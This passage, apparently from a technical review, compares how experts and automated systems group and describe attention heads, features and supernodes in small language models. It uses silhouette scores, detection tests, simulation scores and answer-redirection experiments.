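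The two exchanges have to be separate. Exchanging both halves of heads 10.0 and 10.7 at once would only renumber the heads, so the distance would be 0 even though the two heads have opposite effects.

Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 example sentences. The 18 indirect-object heads form 153 pairs, so measuring this circuit takes 12,240 modified runs, which is easy to do with a model as small as GPT-2.

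### From distances to a score for the groups

The silhouette score turns these distances into a measure of how well a grouping fits. For each head, a is the average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b is the average distance to the heads in the closest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score s is near 1 if the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative if it is closer to another group. A head alone in its group conventionally gets 0. The evaluator averages s over all heads.

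The table works this out for the five name movers and negative name movers, using invented distances.

| Head | Group | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The average is 0.57. If a system puts head 10.7 with the name movers, that head is at a distance of 0.28 from its own group and 0.14 from head 11.10, so its score falls to −0.50. Head 11.10 is now alone and gets 0, the three name movers' scores drop to between 0.42 and 0.48, and the average falls to 0.17. The evaluator can detect the misplaced head without knowing where the experts put it.

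Random groups usually score below 0. On average, a head in a random group is about as far from its own group as from any other, but b uses only the closest other group, which tends to be nearer than the head's own.

### How the experts' groups did

Haklay and colleagues scored the groups from the expert references, from both automated systems and from random assignment. Like theirs, the table leaves out the greater-than circuit, because four of that circuit's twelve components are MLP layers, which have no KQ or OV matrices to exchange.

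| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

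The experts' groups beat random ones on all five circuits, which is good evidence that they reflect something in the models. Their lead over the systems' average groups is large on entity tracking and close to zero on coloured objects. The coloured-objects reference puts duplicate token and induction heads in one group although they attend to different tokens, so it isn't surprising that this grouping looks loose.

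The systems' averages look stronger than they are when compared with the random ones. Putting each head in its own group would score 0 under the usual convention, and six of the ten averages are 0 or lower.

On acronyms, the best automated grouping scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. This is one of several runs, so it doesn't show that either system generally groups heads better than people do. But the distances are fixed once measured, so this particular grouping is tighter than the experts'. The result doesn't include the highest possible score, which a short program could find by scoring all 4,140 ways to group eight heads, without using the descriptions. If the highest score were also 0.30, the automated grouping would be the best possible by this measure, and the experts would have preferred a different one.

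Haklay and colleagues also checked whether the systems' tighter groupings were closer to the experts'. They ranked the groupings by silhouette score and by component assignment accuracy, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.74 means the two scores rate the same grouping as better in 87 per cent of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they do so in half of pairs.

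| Circuit | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.74 |
| Acronyms | 0.51 |
| Entity tracking | 0.38 |
| Coloured objects | 0.32 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 0.03 |

This matters in practice because the systems' groupings vary a lot between runs. Haklay and colleagues suggest running a system several times on a new circuit and keeping the tightest grouping. On the GPT-2 small indirect-object circuit, this would usually select a grouping close to the experts'. On the Pythia circuit, it would match the experts' grouping no better than choosing a run at random. However, the Pythia reference separates heads with similar mechanisms by whether they help the answer, and four of its seven groups contain a single head, so the low correlation could be due to the reference as much as to the test.

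### What else could make two heads look alike

If exchanging two heads changes the model's behaviour only slightly, the heads may do the same thing, or neither may matter much. The backup name movers could also hide the effect of an exchange. In entity tracking, there are 40 value fetchers, so changing two of them might have little effect whatever they do. The evaluator could control for this by removing both heads and dividing the effect of the exchange by the effect of the removal.

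Depth is a more serious problem. A head's matrices are adapted to the vectors that reach its layer, so moving them from layer 2 to layer 10 would probably disrupt the model even if the two heads had the same function. Distances should therefore grow with the number of layers between heads, and expert groups tend to consist of heads in neighbouring layers. Listing the 18 indirect-object heads by layer and number, then cutting the list into groups of 3, 2, 4, 4, 3 and 2, puts 16 of them in the same groups as the experts did. The experts' groups would therefore score highly on this circuit even if the distance measured only depth.

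Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the value fetchers are spread over layers 14 to 29 and the experts' entity-tracking groups still scored 0.17. But the random groups in the comparison match the systems' groups only in size and mix layers and token positions freely, so they are too easy to beat. A stricter baseline would shuffle heads only among nearby layers at the same token position to show how much of the experts' lead remains.

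The exchange also changes a head at every token position at once, so the test can't split head 11.23 into three units the way the entity-tracking reference does.

The test doesn't check names, so a system that swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the negative name movers would keep its silhouette score. It also doesn't rule out memorization, because a system that had memorized the published groups would get the experts' score without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve every problem they found.

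### Human and automated supernodes on the same tests

Features and neurons have no KQ or OV matrices, so researchers test supernodes in other ways. Patel and colleagues tested both the human and the automated supernodes for their 15 annotated graphs, which come from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each supernode, a language model described every member and then condensed those descriptions into one. It did this for the human groups as well, so the names that people had given them played no part. A language model then used the group's description in two tests:

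- **Feature detection:** it picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group, from descriptions of the features.
- **Text detection:** it picks the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

The wrong options come from features in the same graph that were left out of every group.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
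| Automated, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automated groups because the system formed them from descriptions of the features, and the test measures whether a model can use the features' descriptions to match them to the group. People had other evidence, such as the connections in the graph, and may have grouped features whose descriptions differ.

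The wrong options probably add to the advantage. People grouped about 34 features per graph and left out hundreds, some of which would presumably have fitted their groups well. When the system sorts the whole graph, few such features are left out, so the wrong options are easier to reject. This would explain why feature detection stays between 81 and 83 per cent when the system sorts up to 200 features, and rises to 93 per cent when it sorts them all.

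Text detection is the fairer comparison because it uses passages that actually activated the features, and the human and automated groups score about the same on it with both judges. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human groups scored 81.9 per cent and the automated groups from the whole graph scored 81.3. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 72.0 and 70.9.

### Equal scores are not agreement

Two groupings can be equally easy to recognise while dividing the features differently. The graphs that Patel and colleagues show side by side include examples. For a French prompt about the season after spring, the system made a group for features that promote the word "summer", while people used a more general group for seasons and times of year. For a prompt that pairs Mexico with Spanish and the US with English, the system separated countries, nationalities and languages, which people had put into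 broader groups.

Patel and colleagues don't measure how much the two sets of groups overlap. B-cubed precision and recall would measure this overlap if calculated on the features that people grouped. Splitting "nationalities" from "countries" would then lower recall, and the tie in text detection would not affect the result.

Groups can score highly without being useful. Patel and colleagues ran their system on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Only 12 of the system's 1,885 supernodes had names referring to any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after things visible in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign. On 20 of the graphs for these problems, the supernodes still scored 87 per cent on feature detection and 70 per cent on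 text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may reveal nothing about how the model works.

Their test on capital cities is stronger because the right answer is known in advance. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first retrieve "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The system found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such prompts. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the right capital, and amplifying it raised the probability. This is causal evidence for the name "Texas", but only for one step in a task that researchers already understood well.

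### Scoring descriptions of groups that people chose

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the groups fixed and compared the descriptions. They used eight hand-picked supernodes of MLP neurons from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each supernode, they calculated how much each word of a prompt contributes to its activation (input) and how much the supernode contributes to the score of each likely next token (output).

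An expert and a language model saw the same examples with these numbers and described each supernode. A second model, the simulator, then read a description and tried to predict the numbers. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

| Supernode | Input: expert | Input: automated | Output: expert | Output: automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
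| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | **0.78** | **0.77** | **0.65** | **0.81** |

On inputs, the automated and expert descriptions each did better on four supernodes, and the expert descriptions did better on all three that promote a word (such as "say Austin"). On outputs, the automated descriptions did better on seven supernodes and tied on one.

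The comparison wasn't equal, because the language model wrote 20 descriptions of each supernode and only the one selected by the simulator's score was counted. Arora and colleagues report that going from 5 to 20 descriptions substantially raised the scores for inputs, so the tie on inputs probably depends on this selection.

The simulator also predicts numbers for the same examples that the describing model was given. When Arora and colleagues ran their whole system, some of the output descriptions included those numbers. One said that a supernode lowers "Indiana" by 10 and "Indianapolis" by 8. A simulator can copy such figures. If the descriptions of the eight hand-picked supernodes also included them, part of their lead on outputs comes from memorized examples. Testing both sets of descriptions on new examples would show whether it does.

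Since both sides described the same eight groups, this test can't measure how well they agree on grouping. The full run gives a hint that their agreement would be imperfect. It sorted the neurons into 64 groups, including one labelled "Dallas Texas", whereas the hand-picked groups keep the city and the state apart, which separates the first step from the second. Setting the merged group to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, so a group can be causally important and still combine two things experts would separate.

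Arora and colleagues also used the silhouette score, computed from the input and output numbers, to choose how to form the 64 groups. The highest-scoring method (0.27) produced groups of very uneven size, and in 5.2 per cent of the pairs within a group, the two neurons had entirely opposite effects on the output. They chose a method that scored 0.19 and had almost no such pairs. Someone who wanted to keep name movers apart from negative name movers would make the same choice.

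### Redirecting the answer to Austin

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared automated and human supernodes by using both to change a model's answer. They started from a Gemma-2-2B graph for the Dallas prompt. People had annotated a graph for this prompt on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs.

| | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
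| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Features in them | 21 | 458 |
| Influence from prompt to answer that passes through them | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| States redirected to Austin | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

For the last row, the researchers gave the model a prompt about a city in another state. They suppressed the features named after that city, state and capital, amplified those named after Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". Wrong names would lead them to amplify the wrong features, so the test covers names and groups together. The model never answered "Austin" when they used random features, and did so for 6 of the 49 states when they used the most influential features, chosen without regard to names.

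It matters that the model gave a specific new answer, because random features would have scored better on a test that only checked whether the original answer disappeared. In three of the four subject areas that Birardi and Paulo studied, random features weakened the original answer more than the named features did, but they rarely led to the intended answer.

The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to rank the two methods. The human result also depends partly on automated groups, because nobody had annotated the graphs for the other 49 states. Birardi and Paulo used automated groups to suppress the original state in both conditions, and human groups only to amplify Dallas, Texas and Austin.

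The automated and human groups were almost equally successful, though at most 21 of the 458 features in the automated groups, less than 5 per cent, can also be in the human ones. People and the system may have found the same few important features, with the system adding hundreds of others, or they may have found different features that have a similar effect on the model. The redirected answers and the share of influence are consistent with both explanations. On both measures, people got almost the same result with far fewer features, which is an advantage for anyone who has to read the graph.

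### When the experts' descriptions scored lower

In a project from a 2025 research mentoring programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared expert and automated descriptions of 27 learned features in Gemma-2-2B. The automated descriptions came from two systems. One was Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI that prompts a language model to describe the pattern in texts that activate a feature. The other was an agent that could also write its own test sentences, change the feature's activation and score its drafts. The experts wrote their descriptions using the tools on Neuronpedia, which let them try out prompts and change the feature's activation.

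Two of the scores test whether a language model can use a description to predict the feature's behaviour:

- **Detection:** the model reads a description and several sentences, and decides which sentences activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees sentences with some tokens highlighted, and decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

A third score uses text embeddings, which represent each text as a vector.

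| Score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(The summary of the study gives 58, 82 and 84 per cent, but the first figure is the experts' detection score and the other two are averages.)

If half the sentences activate the feature, guessing would score 50 per cent on detection, so the experts' descriptions gave the scorer little help. The three had nearly the same embedding score.

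### Why careful descriptions lost

Some of the experts' descriptions covered more cases than the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, could handle. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59 per cent, although it covers everything in Delphi's. A reader who applied it correctly would still accept every sentence containing "so far", and could make additional errors only on sentences with "thus far" or "to date" that don't activate the feature. Unless the test contained many of those, most of the drop must come from how the scorer applied the longer description.

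Other expert descriptions stated what a feature causes, which gives the scorer little help in detection, where it has to recognise the sentences that activate the feature. One feature predicts that the next word will relate to applications. The expert described this effect and scored 55 per cent, while Delphi described the text in which the feature is active and scored 85.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features they looked at are best described by their effect on the output, and say that the automated methods got all of these wrong.

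Parkhamchuk and Payne also point to weak activations as an explanation. The strongest examples of a feature often show a clean pattern, but more than 98 per cent of activations are weaker and much noisier. Experts who tried to cover the weaker ones added qualifications, which made the description harder to apply. This is plausible, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the experts were further behind Delphi on the simplest features. For the five features where a single token accounts for at least half of the activation, the experts averaged 70.0 per cent and Delphi 89.5. For the five most diffuse features, the figures were 59.5 and 76.2.

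The agent also had the advantage of being able to score its drafts, while the experts, as far as the study describes, wrote theirs without feedback from the scorer. In one case the agent rephrased a description 45 times for an improvement of 2 per cent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's because that style scored higher. The agent had a tool for measuring a feature's effect on the output but seldom used it, since the results didn't raise the score. In the study by Arora and colleagues, the best of 20 attempts had a similar advantage.

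### What the result says about the scorer and the experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that there may be a limit to how well features can be described, because many don't have a clean meaning that fits in one sentence. The experts' low scores are poor evidence for this. If the experts' descriptions are more accurate, as the researchers believe, the scorer rated them too low, and its highest score doesn't show how well anyone could describe the feature. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one also scored higher than both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest score possible on the test.

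The scorer does not measure some qualities that people care about. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features by hand and rejected 19 of them. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven left out that the feature is about the output, two were wrong, and three were hard to read. A method can therefore average 85 per cent on detection even if a careful reader would reject more than a third of its descriptions.

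However, some of the experts' low scores reflect faults in their descriptions, not just in the scorer. One expert description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5 per cent on detection and 26.5 per cent on fuzzing. A description that is merely hard to apply should score about the same as guessing, so scores this low mean that the description led the scorer to the wrong sentences. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the description was accurate in manual testing, but people who test their own description tend to choose sentences that it already covers. The researchers also set the five criteria by which the experts' descriptions count as "better".

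Human scorers could help decide between the two explanations. If people who hadn't seen the feature could use the expert descriptions to pick the right sentences, the problem would be with Claude Haiku 4.5. If they also scored 58 per cent, the descriptions would be too complicated to use or simply wrong. Descriptions of effects need a separate test, in which the reader predicts which words become more likely when the researcher amplifies the feature.

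An automated description that closely matched the expert's wording would presumably score about 58 per cent on detection too. A developer who tuned a system on detection would move its descriptions away from the experts', which would lower its naming agreement score if the judge compared descriptions by meaning. Neither score can replace the other, and where they conflict someone has to look at the feature.

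The same approach could test the names given to components of the indirect-object circuit. A reader would get a description of head 9.9 and some new sentences, then predict which token the head attends to most and whether removing the head makes the recipient's name more or less likely. The expert and automated descriptions of that head differ on whether it carries a name's identity. To test this directly, the evaluator would first have to disable the other two name movers and the backup heads, then replace head 9.9's output with its output from a sentence with a different recipient.
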